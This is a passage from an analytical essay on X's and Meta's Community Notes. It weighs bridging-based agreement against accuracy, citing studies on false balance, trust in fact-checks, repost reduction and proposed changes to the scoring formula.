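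If these reports are right, Facebook adjusted its enforcement after seeing which side it would affect. Bridging has no step for making such an adjustment. Suppose moderators find 90 pages on the right and 10 on the left that break the same rule. A company that wants equal totals would remove ten from each side and leave 80 up, however strong the evidence against them. Under bridging, notes on posts from all 100 pages could appear if both sides accepted them. In practice, X has displayed about 2.3 notes on Republicans' posts for every one on Democrats'.

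Under both approaches, a group's resistance can protect false claims that it likes. Kaplan reportedly warned of a backlash from conservatives, and bridging gives weight to objections from the side a note corrects. But under bridging, a note can still be shown if it persuades enough of that group, whereas better evidence would not help once a company had filled its quota.

### Where the idea of false balance comes from

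Much of the research on false balance concerns journalism, especially coverage of climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, studied news articles about global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. They sampled 636 of 3,543 articles, and 340 of those sampled were relevant to whether humans were contributing to the warming.

| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 articles |
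|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations | 52.65% |
| Presented both, but emphasized the human contribution | 35.29% |
| Presented both, but emphasized doubts about it | 6.18% |
| Presented only the case for a human contribution | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with the scientific consensus, which they took mainly from reports by the United Nations climate panel. They found a statistically significant difference in every year from 1990 onward. They thought the articles in the second row, which presented both views but emphasized the human contribution, came closest to the science, so they did not object to every mention of a skeptic.

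They also offer an explanation that applies to Community Notes. Reporters often lack the time or expertise to check a scientific claim, and earlier researchers had described balance as "a surrogate for validity checks". Agreement between camps has a similar role in bridging, because the formula does not check a note's sources. But a note needs both sides to approve the same text, while a reporter can quote two opponents who don't accept each other's claims.

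False balance means presenting claims as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal, so Boykoff and Boykoff's paper is weaker where it moves from evidence to policy. ScienceBlog reports their finding that 78% of articles gave "balanced" coverage of what to do about global warming. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that press coverage of the science had a false-balance problem, but argues that the paper confuses what the science says with what people ought to do. The choice between voluntary and mandatory measures depends partly on values, so an article can present both fairly. Likewise, a note can correct a false statistic about immigration without taking a position on immigration policy.

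The 2004 figures are also out of date. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) updated the research by analyzing 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. Grist reports that the share of coverage that accurately reflected the consensus rose from 87% to 92% over those years. Several conservative papers did significantly worse, according to Lab Manager's *Majority of Climate Change News Coverage Now Accurate*.

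False balance persists elsewhere. *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review of the controversy over the painkiller and autism, criticizes coverage of a September 2025 announcement for presenting the president's warnings and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

### What a pair of experts does to readers

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether balanced articles mislead people, which counting such articles does not show. In one experiment, he recruited 402 Americans online and showed each a statement about economics, with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

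The economists largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars. They were divided on the other two. For instance, 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs.

Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read two short comments, and the instructions explained that one came from an economist who agreed and the other from an economist who disagreed. On the issues where the economists largely agreed, people who read the comments perceived less agreement than people who saw only the percentages. They were also less inclined to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. On the divided issues, the comments made little difference to perceived agreement.

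The effect was modest, but every participant had the exact percentages on the screen. Readers of ordinary news articles usually have less information.

Koehler found a similar pattern in three experiments with film reviews. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, then estimated its overall score on a review site. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films. The differences were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations, with the largest in the experiment that made participants pay attention to each excerpt by having them rate it.

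These subjects are very different from election fraud. Koehler did not test scientific controversies, and he notes that people with strong opinions might respond differently. Later experiments on climate change partly address these gaps. Imundo (2021) found in three experiments that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert consensus, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* also found that falsely balanced articles reduced perceived consensus.

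It is less clear how much this changes what people do. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, a study of vaccination, found that people who perceived more scientific consensus were more supportive of vaccines, but did not find that the perception caused the support.

### Can a sentence about the evidence repair the damage?

One remedy is to present both positions and tell readers where most of the evidence lies. In Imundo's experiments, people who read such a statement after the contrarian arguments did not think scientists agreed any less, and some of their beliefs moved toward the science. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, telling readers about the scientific consensus worked best, though warning them about false balance beforehand also neutralized its effect.

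Koehler's results are less encouraging, because his participants had precise figures and the paired comments still affected them. The difference may be that Koehler gave people a table to interpret, whereas a weight-of-evidence statement tells them directly which view most experts hold. The topics also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

Adding more speakers to the better-supported side of a debate seems to do little to reduce the other side's influence. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German university students, a mock television debate about vaccination against an invented disease. Some versions had three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, and others had five advocates and one opponent. The debate reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated,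 and the researchers found no evidence that outnumbering the opponent made the drop smaller.

A general warning about false balance before the debate helped, although the effects were small. In the last of the three experiments, the warning protected people's intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine, but had no significant effect on their general attitude toward vaccination.

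A note can mention an objection without creating false balance. "Critics have questioned how the county handles election materials, but its disposal record shows that these ballots were blank" includes both the dispute and what the evidence supports. The softer note about the shredding truck left out the second part.

These experiments do not show whether a vague note is worse than none. Without a note, readers see only the false claim, so even a vague note such as "county officials say the ballots were blank" gives them a reason to hesitate. A vague note does the most harm if it replaces a clear correction that could have won agreement.

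### Has bridging made notes vaguer?

In principle, the scoring rule can favor watered-down notes. In the earlier worked example, the bland Note C scored higher than an accurate note that one camp resented. But writers may also respond by finding better sources or dropping insults.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared English-language notes from before and after Twitter switched from majority rule to bridging at the end of February 2022. The earlier period began in July 2021 and the later one ended in September 2022. After filtering out some notes and raters, including those with too few ratings, they had 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors across the two periods.

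Bertani and colleagues fitted the bridging model to the periods before and after Twitter stopped using majority rule. After the switch, the viewpoint factors of contributors and notes were less sharply divided into two clusters. The same was true when the analysis was limited to contributors who were active in both periods, so newcomers do not fully explain the change. Contributors also split less neatly into two opposing groups when the researchers examined who approved of whose notes. But the share of relations between contributors that were negative rose from 32% to 39%.

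The average helpfulness score did not change significantly. This score comes from the same ratings as the viewpoint factors and does not measure accuracy, so the result is not enough to conclude that notes became less partisan without getting worse.

Suppose the first note about the shredding truck had also mocked Party A's supporters, and more of them liked it than in the original example. The writer could revise the note by removing either the joke or the link to the disposal record. The ratings below are invented, and the scores use the simplified formula from earlier.

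| Version of the note | Approval on Party B's side | Approval on Party A's side | Helpfulness score | Size of viewpoint factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the joke and the record | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Without the joke | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Without the record | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |

Either revision makes the note less divisive without changing its helpfulness score, the pattern Bertani and colleagues found. Removing the joke improves the note, but without the record readers lose the evidence. The model cannot distinguish between the two revisions if they receive the same ratings.

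Scores are also difficult to compare across periods. The model estimates a global baseline for each period, and part of any general rise or fall in approval goes into that baseline instead of the notes' scores.

Bertani and colleagues also asked outsiders to judge 160 randomly chosen notes, 80 from each period. Ten people evaluated each note after reading the post. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 versus 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. This check had the advantage of not depending on contributors' ratings. But the researchers asked whether each note was helpful, not whether it was accurate or left out something important. They also chose the notes without regard to display status, so the result does not show whether notes that reached agreement were better or worse than those that did not.

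The topics may also have changed. If contributors wrote more about scams and less about elections after the switch, the notes would look less partisan even if nobody changed how they wrote about elections. Bertani and colleagues did not compare topics, and they acknowledge that growth in the number of contributors and other platform changes could have affected the results.

DiResta described rejections of notes that went beyond a narrow reply, which suggests that writers face pressure over what they include. Opposing raters are also harsh toward notes that cite high-quality sites, which might lead a writer to leave out a strong source. Neither observation shows that writers weaken their notes, and a narrow reply may be all that a false post needs.

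### How to recognize a diluted note

A note can use neutral wording and widely trusted sources without creating false balance. If a post claims that a video shows yesterday's bombing, a note linking to the same video from 2019 can persuade people on both sides without being any less accurate. Displayed notes on COVID-19 vaccines were accurate 97% of the time, which suggests that notes can win agreement and be accurate even on a divisive subject.

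But a note can mislead by omission even if every sentence is accurate. A more useful test is whether the version that won agreement drops or weakens a true, relevant claim. The softer note about the shredding truck fails this test because it leaves out the photograph's age and the disposal record, and attributes a fact to county officials when the record establishes it. A revision that removed only an insult would pass.

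The word "relevant" matters because notes are short. A note on the Los Angeles rumor could omit how many votes Karen Bass gained and still correct the claim that Spencer Pratt gained none. But if it omitted Pratt's gain, or replaced it with "counting is still under way", readers would be unsure whether the rumor was true.

Softening a claim is dilution only if the evidence supports the stronger version, and the evidence may change. In late May 2020, a note that treated a new study of hydroxychloroquine in the medical journal *The Lancet* as conclusive would have sounded stronger than one that called the evidence uncertain. After the journal retracted the study in early June, the cautious note would have looked better.

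Researchers could apply this test to posts that have both displayed and hidden notes. Reviewers who did not know which notes were displayed would list each note's factual claims, check them, and mark those a reader would need to judge the post. If displayed notes regularly left out necessary claims that hidden notes on the same posts included, that would be good evidence that requiring agreement favors diluted wording. The Los Angeles notes cannot be used this way because X displayed none of them.

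Ordinary readers would have trouble applying the test themselves, since X shows them only the note that won.

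## What is gained in legitimacy, and what is paid for it in accuracy?

Requiring agreement reduces accuracy whenever it keeps an accurate correction hidden. Defenders of the requirement accept this loss because they think people are more likely to believe corrections that their own side has accepted. The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In a large experiment, Americans trusted notes more than bare warning labels from experts, but mainly because the notes gave reasons, which experts could also give.

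### Trust is not the same as authority

Accuracy here includes coverage, since a platform that displays only true notes still does badly if most false posts have no note. Legitimacy is a separate goal, and a system can have either without the other. If both parties' supporters shared a false belief about a medicine, a note repeating it could satisfy both groups. A careful judge could be right about the shredding truck and still persuade none of Party A's supporters.

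A survey can measure legitimacy in the sense of whether people accept the procedure. Whether its authority is justified, so that they ought to accept it, is a separate question. Party A's supporters might distrust a fact-checker because a commentator lied about her, and that distrust wouldn't be evidence that her work is bad. They might also trust a system only because it never corrects them.

### Must the losing side accept the verdict?

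The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. Political power, he holds, needs a justification acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. By the same reasoning, fact-checkers could be right about the ballots and still lack the standing to settle the matter for Party A's supporters.

Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn make a more practical case in *Bridging Systems* (2023). They want platforms to increase understanding and trust across divides so that opponents can argue productively and cooperate.

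Estlund's requirement applies to the justification for the arrangement as a whole, so it does not give each camp a veto over each correction. People can likewise accept the rules of an election without liking the winner. The requirement also counts only qualified points of view, which makes it possible to discount people who would reject any evidence against their side, though the camps would then argue about who is qualified. Estlund also thinks democratic authority rests partly on a tendency to reach good decisions, so accuracy is part of the justification. Bridging instead uses the approval that raters actually give each note, whatever their reasons.

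Estlund was writing about laws, which the state enforces. A note leaves the post up and forces nobody to believe anything, so his argument is stronger against penalties than against notes. According to the Oversight Board, Meta can reduce the distribution of posts that its fact-checking partners rate false, but a note has no such effect. Party A's supporters have a stronger claim to be consulted before a platform hides their post than before it adds a link to the county's disposal record.

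The rule also affects the people whom false posts harm. Election officials accused of destroying ballots could reasonably reject a procedure that lets their accusers' supporters keep the disposal record hidden. The Board describes a related danger, in which two dominant groups that disagree about most things share a prejudice against a minority and approve a misleading note about that minority without its agreement.

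A judge whom everyone trusts is hard to find. That is a good reason to choose a procedure both sides could accept in advance, but it doesn't show that both sides must approve every result.

### What the experiment on trust found

The best evidence that community notes earn trust comes from Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024), in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*. They showed 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading, to 1,810 Americans, 52% of whom preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Some posts suited Republicans, some suited Democrats and some were neutral.

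The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw only the posts. The second saw every misleading post with a flag attributed to expert fact-checkers, the third with a flag attributed to community fact-checkers, and the fourth with a note that X had displayed explaining what was wrong. Participants rated how misleading each post was and, if they saw a fact-check, how much they trusted it. The table shows their answers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

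| | Expert flag | Community flag | Community note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the fact-check | 59 | 57 | 63 |
| Rise in perceived misleadingness of misleading posts | 7.1 | 6.0 | 9.6 |
| The same rise among Biden supporters | 8.5 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| The same rise among Trump supporters | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.1 |

Notes did better than expert flags with both parties. The result most favorable to notes came from Trump supporters judging misleading posts that suited their own side, which they would be most tempted to believe. They rated these posts 4.5 points more misleading with a note than with an expert flag.

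It is less clear that agreement caused the improvement. If people trusted their peers more than experts, the community flag should have done better than the expert flag, but it did slightly worse. Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that the explanation in the note mattered more than its source. They did not test an expert flag with an explanation, which might have done as well as the community note. They also did not compare notes that had won agreement with notes that had not, so the experiment can't isolate what agreement adds.

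The gain in trust was also smallest where it matters most for legitimacy. Among Trump supporters, replacing an expert flag with a note raised trust by 4.2 points on neutral posts but only 2.3 points on posts that suited their side. People who said they rarely relied on fact-checks did not trust notes statistically significantly more than expert flags. A system meant to win over people who distrust fact-checkers would need to do better with this group.

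Notes also lose most of their lead over expert flags when accurate posts are included. When misleading posts carried expert flags, people rated the posts without flags 5.2 points less misleading. With notes, the drop was 3.2 points. This effect helped participants judge posts correctly, because every unflagged post in the experiment was accurate. Counting both effects, notes improved people's ability to tell misleading posts from accurate ones by 6.4 points and expert flags by 6.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

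On a real platform, many false posts also have no label, so the same reassurance would mislead readers. Notes have a smaller effect, which is an advantage for each unlabeled post, but a system that displays few notes also leaves more false posts unlabeled.

### Displayed notes slow a post down, but late

A correction can also stop people from sharing a false post. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts on X between March and June 2023. All had at least one proposed note, and X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. For each of those 6,757, the researchers built a comparison from posts whose notes X never displayed, weighting them so that their combined views, likes and reposts closely matched those of the noted post until its note appeared. They then compared engagement over the next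 48 hours.

| | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The second column is smaller because much of the activity came before the note. The fastest quarter of notes, which appeared within about 12 hours, reduced a post's total reposts by 24.9%. The slowest quarter, which took more than 47 hours, reduced them by 0.1%.

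Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in a larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*. From 237,677 English posts, they estimate that a displayed note cut later reposts by 62.0%, but total reposts over the first 36 hours by only 15.3%. Half of a post's reposts typically came within about six hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. They estimate that total reposts would have fallen by 53.1% if every note had appeared two hours after the post.

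Delay may also explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no drop specific to misleading posts when Twitter expanded the program. Engagement fell in parallel for misleading and non-misleading fact-checked posts. It compared posts from before and after the expansion and did not track each post before and after its note appeared.

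The agreement requirement causes only part of the delay. Someone has to notice the post, research it and write the note before anyone can rate it. Professional fact-checks also often take many hours or days.

Chuai and colleagues also estimated that displaying a note roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. They compared posts whose notes scored just above and just below the 0.40 threshold for display. An author might delete a post because they accepted the correction, or only because they found it embarrassing.

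These estimates describe only posts that received a note. If notes appear on 10% of false posts and cut those posts' lifetime reposts by 11.6%, total reposts of false posts fall by about 1.2%, assuming the posts are equally popular. The reduction would be larger if notes appeared mainly on the most popular posts.

### How much coverage would notes need?

A simple calculation can weigh stronger corrections against scarcer ones. Suppose that expert labels appear on 40% of false posts and make each one seem 5 points more misleading to readers on the side it favors. Averaged over all false posts, the gain is 2.0 points. Suppose that notes appear on 10% and shift perceptions by 9.5 points. Their average gain is 0.95, less than half as much, even though each note does nearly twice as much good. To break even, notes would have to cover

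> 40% × 5 ÷ 9.5 = 21% of false posts.

Of these inputs, only the 4.5-point gap between 5 and 9.5 comes directly from an experiment. Drolsbach and colleagues measured it among Trump supporters for posts that suited their side. The 5 points for an expert label is an assumption, close to the 5.5 they measured among Trump supporters for misleading posts of all kinds. The 10% for notes is also an assumption. It is similar to X's display rate, but that rate is a share of proposed notes, not of false posts.

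The 40% for expert labels has the least support, and may be far too generous. The Oversight Board found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues at Meta. Changing the inputs changes the answer considerably:

| Expert coverage | Effect of an expert label | Effect of a note | Coverage that notes need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 9.5 | 21% |
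| 40% | 7.1 (average for all participants) | 9.6 (average for all participants) | 30% |
| 40% | 9.5 (if experts explained their verdicts equally well) | 9.5 | 40% |
| 15% | 5 | 9.5 | 8% |

In the last row, notes at 10% coverage would beat the experts. The third row matters most for the legitimacy argument, because notes lose their advantage if experts can match it by giving reasons.

The calculation also assumes that the correction is already in place when each reader sees the post. Slaughter and colleagues' figures imply that only about 37% of a noted post's views came after the note appeared. If expert labels arrived equally late, both averages would shrink by the same proportion and the break-even point would stay at 21%. If only 20% of views came after the expert labels, notes would need to cover just 11% to break even.

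The calculation leaves out any lasting effect on trust. If biased or clumsy labels make people distrust later corrections, the experts' average gain will shrink over time. Meta claimed that roughly this had happened.

### Meta, its Oversight Board and the fact-checkers

When Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking program in January 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had "destroyed more trust than they've created". FIRE, a free-speech organization that quoted him, argued that a community with diverse views would be less vulnerable to bias and easier to trust. According to WORLD's *Meta to retool fact-checking system with focus on free speech*, Meta also complained that the fact-checkers had flagged legitimate speech, which its automated systems then showed to fewer people.

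These reasons combine a claim about how people see fact-checkers with a claim about the fact-checkers' work. The first is well supported, since surveys cited by Drolsbach and colleagues found that 70% of Republicans and half of American adults thought fact-checkers were biased. But widespread suspicion doesn't show that the verdicts were wrong. Most Trump supporters in the experiment also rated the fact-checks they saw as at least somewhat trustworthy.

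The Oversight Board's March 2026 opinion neither endorsed nor opposed expanding Community Notes to other countries. The Board accepted that notes can seem more legitimate than generic warning labels, and that adding context restricts speech less than demoting posts. It doubted notes as Meta's main tool against misinformation because they are few, slow and dependent on reliable outside sources. Those sources include the professional fact-checkers whom Meta had stopped paying in the United States. A platform that replaces fact-checkers with notes may therefore make the notes worse.

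One of the Board's examples is the 2024 riots that followed a stabbing in Southport, England. Five high-profile accounts that spread false information posted 1,060 times at the height of the riots, and one of those posts received a note on X. Some of the posts presumably needed no correction, so the share without a note isn't a failure rate.

When Meta began testing notes in Latin America in September 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) urged the company not to treat them as "a direct replacement for factchecking". They also asked it to release data on the American program's performance before any expansion. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, a report from the news agency AFP, the Board called notes an inadequate replacement. The Board was more qualified in its opinion, where it recognized that notes could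 help where professional fact-checkers are scarce.

Fact-checkers reply that their work adds information and does not suppress speech, as in CIVICUS's *Fact-checking is not censorship, but a tool to provide context and evidence* (2026), an interview with the director of the Argentine organization Chequeado. This describes the fact-checks themselves fairly, but it describes the penalties Meta attached to them less well. Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution* adds that fact-checkers choose claims by their potential harm, whereas notes systems do not. Full Fact is a British fact-checking organization, and AFP is also one of Meta's fact-checking partners, so both have a stake in the outcome.

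The fact-checkers' strongest numbers concern coverage. Meta published around 900 notes in the first six months of the American program, according to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*. Over the same period in the European Union, fact-checkers' work led to labels on about 35 million Facebook posts. But the first figure counts notes and the second counts labeled posts, and Meta can use one fact-check to label many posts.

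The American program has since grown. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, cites Meta's figures of more than 50,000 notes in a year and a half, and over 200 million people in the United States who saw one in July 2026. He objects that these totals are little help in judging whether the notes work. They also don't include the number of false posts that got no note, which the break-even calculation would require.

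### When one party receives most of the corrections

In the data that Renault and colleagues studied, X displayed 2.3 notes on Republicans' posts for every one on Democrats' posts, even though it required cross-party agreement. If Republicans take this as proof of bias, the system could lose the trust that was supposed to justify hiding so many accurate notes.

Drolsbach and colleagues showed participants a politically balanced set of posts, so their study can't settle whether correcting one party more often lowers trust. Their results suggest that the direct effect would be small. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's average trust was 58 for fact-checks of misleading posts that suited their own side and 62 for fact-checks of those that suited the other side. If 70% of the notes that Republicans see correct their own side, their average trust would be 59.2, compared with 60 for an even split.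 But this assumes that people judge each note separately. Someone who sees seven corrections of Republicans for every three of Democrats may start to distrust the whole program.

Slaughter and colleagues offer some reassurance, finding that notes on X cut later reposts by 55.1% for right-leaning posts and 41.8% for left-leaning ones. They had expected a larger effect on left-leaning posts, since earlier research found Republicans less likely to rate notes as helpful. They warn that other differences between the posts could explain the gap. The figures also don't show who stopped reposting, so some of the decline may have come from people who don't share the poster's politics.

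Agreement also lets a platform answer charges of bias in a way fact-checkers can't, by pointing out that people who usually disagree approved the note. But a note can pass even when most of one camp opposes it. Telling that camp that "both sides" found the note helpful would then be misleading, and its members would have reason to resent the claim.

De la Fuente and colleagues found signs of wide trust in Community Notes across the political spectrum, including among some users whose posts had received notes. But they suggest that trust could fall if notes appeared more often on controversial claims. They call this a paradox of consensus but did not test it. If they are right, part of the trust people now express depends on notes not appearing in the disputes where accurate corrections would matter most.

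## Can the scoring rule be changed to keep accurate corrections?

Several changes would get Note B displayed, the accurate correction that one camp approves at 0.95 and the other at 0.15, but most would also get a misleading note with the same ratings displayed. To tell the two apart, a platform needs information that those ratings don't contain, such as how well each rater judged earlier notes or what an expert thinks. Users then have to trust whoever supplies that information.

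X already uses some of these changes. Researchers have tested others on old ratings or with recruited readers, and the rest are only proposals. The tests mostly measure how well a formula predicts ratings or which note people prefer, and none measures how many more accurate corrections a change would keep.

### Lowering the threshold

Note B scores 0.35 in the simplified example, so cutting the threshold from 0.40 to 0.35 would display it. The two camps' approval would then have to average 0.55 instead of 0.60. At a threshold of 0.30, the formula would hardly require agreement, because a note with approval of 0.99 in one camp and 0.01 in the other would reach the threshold. X also requires the size of a note's viewpoint factor to be below 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, but this note would meet that requirement with a factor of 0.49.

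Lowering the threshold makes displayed notes less legitimate because it weakens Twitter's promise that they would have the approval of "enough people from different points of view". Twitter made this promise in its announcement of March 3, 2022, which Bertani and colleagues reproduce.

Twitter tried something similar in the autumn of 2022, when it relaxed its standard for a helpful note. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared posts from before and after October 1 of that year. The share of posts whose first note eventually became Helpful rose from 6.1% to 12.6% on controversial topics, such as national politics and public health, and rose more on other topics, from 6.2% to 19.9%. Twitter also changed its rules for raters at about the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the looser standard.

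A platform could lower the threshold only where raters are scarce, such as in small language communities. *Two Fault Lines* advises against this. X displays 7.76% of notes in Greek script, compared with 10.85% of all notes, but the median Greek note has only 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. Adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate is 11.68%. The problem is a shortage of raters, and an organized group can most easily outnumber everyone else when the pool of raters is small.

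### Adding a second line of disagreement

The formula places all raters on one viewpoint scale. Wojcik and colleagues found in 2022 that a second scale barely improved its predictions, but *Two Fault Lines* reports a clearer gain with far more data. On ratings not used to fit the model, the typical error fell about 6%, from 0.3085 with one scale to 0.2899 with two. A third scale reduced it by only another 0.0008. When the researchers shuffled the ratings at random, a second scale did not improve the predictions, so the gain probably reflects real disagreement.

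The researchers interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. To check that the second scale didn't just reflect particular topics, they estimated raters' positions without notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used those positions to predict ratings on those two subjects. The second scale improved these predictions more than the first did. However, the researchers did not measure trust directly, and some of the pattern may reflect region or language.

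With only a political scale, the software can miss agreement between people who often disagree. Two left-leaning raters, one who trusts health agencies and one who doesn't, may both approve of a note about vaccines, but they are in the same place on that scale. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second scale, and 11.7% of those that caused the most.

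Note B has a different problem, because it divides raters politically. X displayed only 0.45% of the notes that split raters on the political scale but bridged the second one. Merely adding a scale wouldn't help these notes. Suppose that half of each political camp trusts institutions, and that trust makes no difference to how raters judge Note B. Regrouping the raters by trust gives approval of 0.55 in both groups. The average approval and the helpfulness score of 0.35 are both unchanged.

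The result depends on how the platform uses the second scale. Requiring agreement on both scales would be stricter than the present rule, while accepting agreement on either would be looser. For example, X could display any note that at least half of each trust group approves. Note B would pass with 0.55. But a note that everyone in one party likes and everyone in the other rejects would also pass, since its approval would be 0.50 in each trust group. *Two Fault Lines* does not specify how to combine the scales.

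A second scale would probably help least with election rumors. Raters split almost entirely along the political scale on notes about elections, immigration and guns, but they split along both scales on notes about Ukraine and Gaza.

### Weighting raters by their record

X already rewards a good record by giving contributors points when their ratings match a note's eventual status. Twitter introduced this system, called Rating Impact, in September 2022. Alimohammadi and colleagues found signs that raters responded by conforming. The share of raters in the larger camp rose from 58.4% to 63.1%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

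Conformity could help Note B if members of the resentful camp approved it because they expected it to win. But raters can also protect their points by avoiding disputes. Among raters in the smaller camp, the share of ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Under the basic formula, Note B scores even lower if the resentful camp doesn't rate it than if the camp votes against it.

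These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of Rating Impact. Notes reached all American users in October 2022, the month Musk bought Twitter, and either event could have changed who rated notes and how.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose judging raters differently. Their model removes a rater's leniency and viewpoint, then measures how closely what remains follows the estimated quality of the notes:

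> predicted rating = global baseline + rater leniency + (rater's sensitivity × helpfulness score) + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The current formula treats everyone's sensitivity as 1. Suppose one supporter of Party A rejects every correction of the party, while another rejects the weak corrections and accepts the strong ones. Only the second person's ratings help distinguish good notes from bad ones, so the new model gives that person more influence.

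Goyal and colleagues tested this offline on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. The new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the current formula's accuracy, measured as closeness to each model's own later estimates. They acknowledge that a model could score well on this measure by settling quickly on a wrong answer, so they also simulated ratings of notes whose quality they knew. With 30% bad raters, the new model's error was about a quarter lower.

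Note B would probably stay hidden. The weights are fairly close together, at about 0.8 for a rater at the 10th percentile and 1.2 for one at the 90th. Suppose that in the resentful camp, the 15% who approve of Note B have a weight of 1.2 and the 85% who reject it have a weight of 0.8, while everyone in the other camp has a weight of 1. Fitting the simplified model again gives Note B a score of almost exactly 0.40. Even that score would require nearly the whole camp to rate as poorly as the bottom tenth of raters. In the real data, the average weights on the two sides were 0.98 and 1.01. The similar averages make the method easier to defend as politically neutral, but they also mean it mainly helps notes that lack ratings, rather than notes on which the camps disagree.

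Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how predictable their ratings are, given their viewpoint and leniency. They want people who consistently disagree with the majority to keep their influence. In an offline test, this weighting reduced the average prediction error by 5.73%.

But loyal partisans are very predictable. Goyal and colleagues examined a closely related scheme and found that its weights rose sharply with how ideologically extreme a rater was. On Note B, the least predictable raters are those who disagree with their own camp. If they counted half as much as the others, approval would become 0.97 in one camp and 0.08 in the other, and the score would fall to 0.33. Predicting ratings better therefore doesn't guarantee better notes.

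### Testing raters on known answers

All these weights come from the ratings themselves. A platform could instead mix in notes whose accuracy it has already established, and give more weight to raters who judge them correctly. If the people in the resentful camp who approve of Note B judged those notes well and counted twice as much as the camp's other members, approval there would rise from 0.15 to 0.26, and Note B would score 0.405, enough to be shown.

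This is only a proposal, and choosing the test notes would be difficult. Someone who can recognize a misdated video may still reject every correction of their own party. Test notes about partisan claims would reveal more, but the platform would have to decide which claims are true. Goyal and colleagues observe that any such labels are likely to draw criticism from at least one side. Raters who learned to recognize the test notes could also answer those honestly and vote with their party on the rest.

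### Using tags for accuracy and sources

X's Note Diligence score uses the tags that raters attach when a note seems inaccurate or badly sourced. The score can keep a poor note from being shown, but it can't get Note B shown, because Note B is already hidden.

X could instead raise the score of notes that both camps consider well sourced. A bonus of 0.05 would be enough for Note B. This would work if some raters who dislike a note still admit that its sources are sound. *Two Fault Lines* cites research in which a link to an outside source more than doubled the odds that raters judged a note helpful. But raters from the opposing camp were especially harsh on notes that cited high-quality sites, so their tags might show the same split. A camp that wanted to block a note could also mark its sources as unreliable.

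### Rewarding people who accept corrections of their own side

Party A's supporters have little partisan reason to approve a correction of Party A, so their approval is good evidence that the correction is accurate. A platform could count that approval double. This would raise Note B's score to 0.405, the same score it received when the Party A supporters who approved it had done well on the test.

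The reward also attracts impostors. X infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a supporter of Party B could rate notes as a supporter of Party A would for a few weeks, and the software would place that person in Party A's camp. Suppose a misleading note about Party A has approval of 0.95 in Party B's camp, and two of the 20 raters in Party A's camp also approve of it. Four impostors would have to join Party A's camp and approve of the note for it to appear under the present formula, but only one would be needed if approval against one's own side counted double.

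A different version would give people who accept corrections of their own side extra weight in all their later ratings, and Party A's loyal supporters could exploit it. They could approve a few harmless corrections, such as ones about misdated videos, and then use the extra weight against Note B. If the 17 people who reject Note B had doubled their weight this way and the three who approve had not, approval in their camp would fall from 0.15 to 0.08 and the note's score would fall to 0.32. The same reward can therefore help accurate notes, promote misleading ones or make it easier to block a note, depending on who exploits it.

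### Asking raters to predict one another

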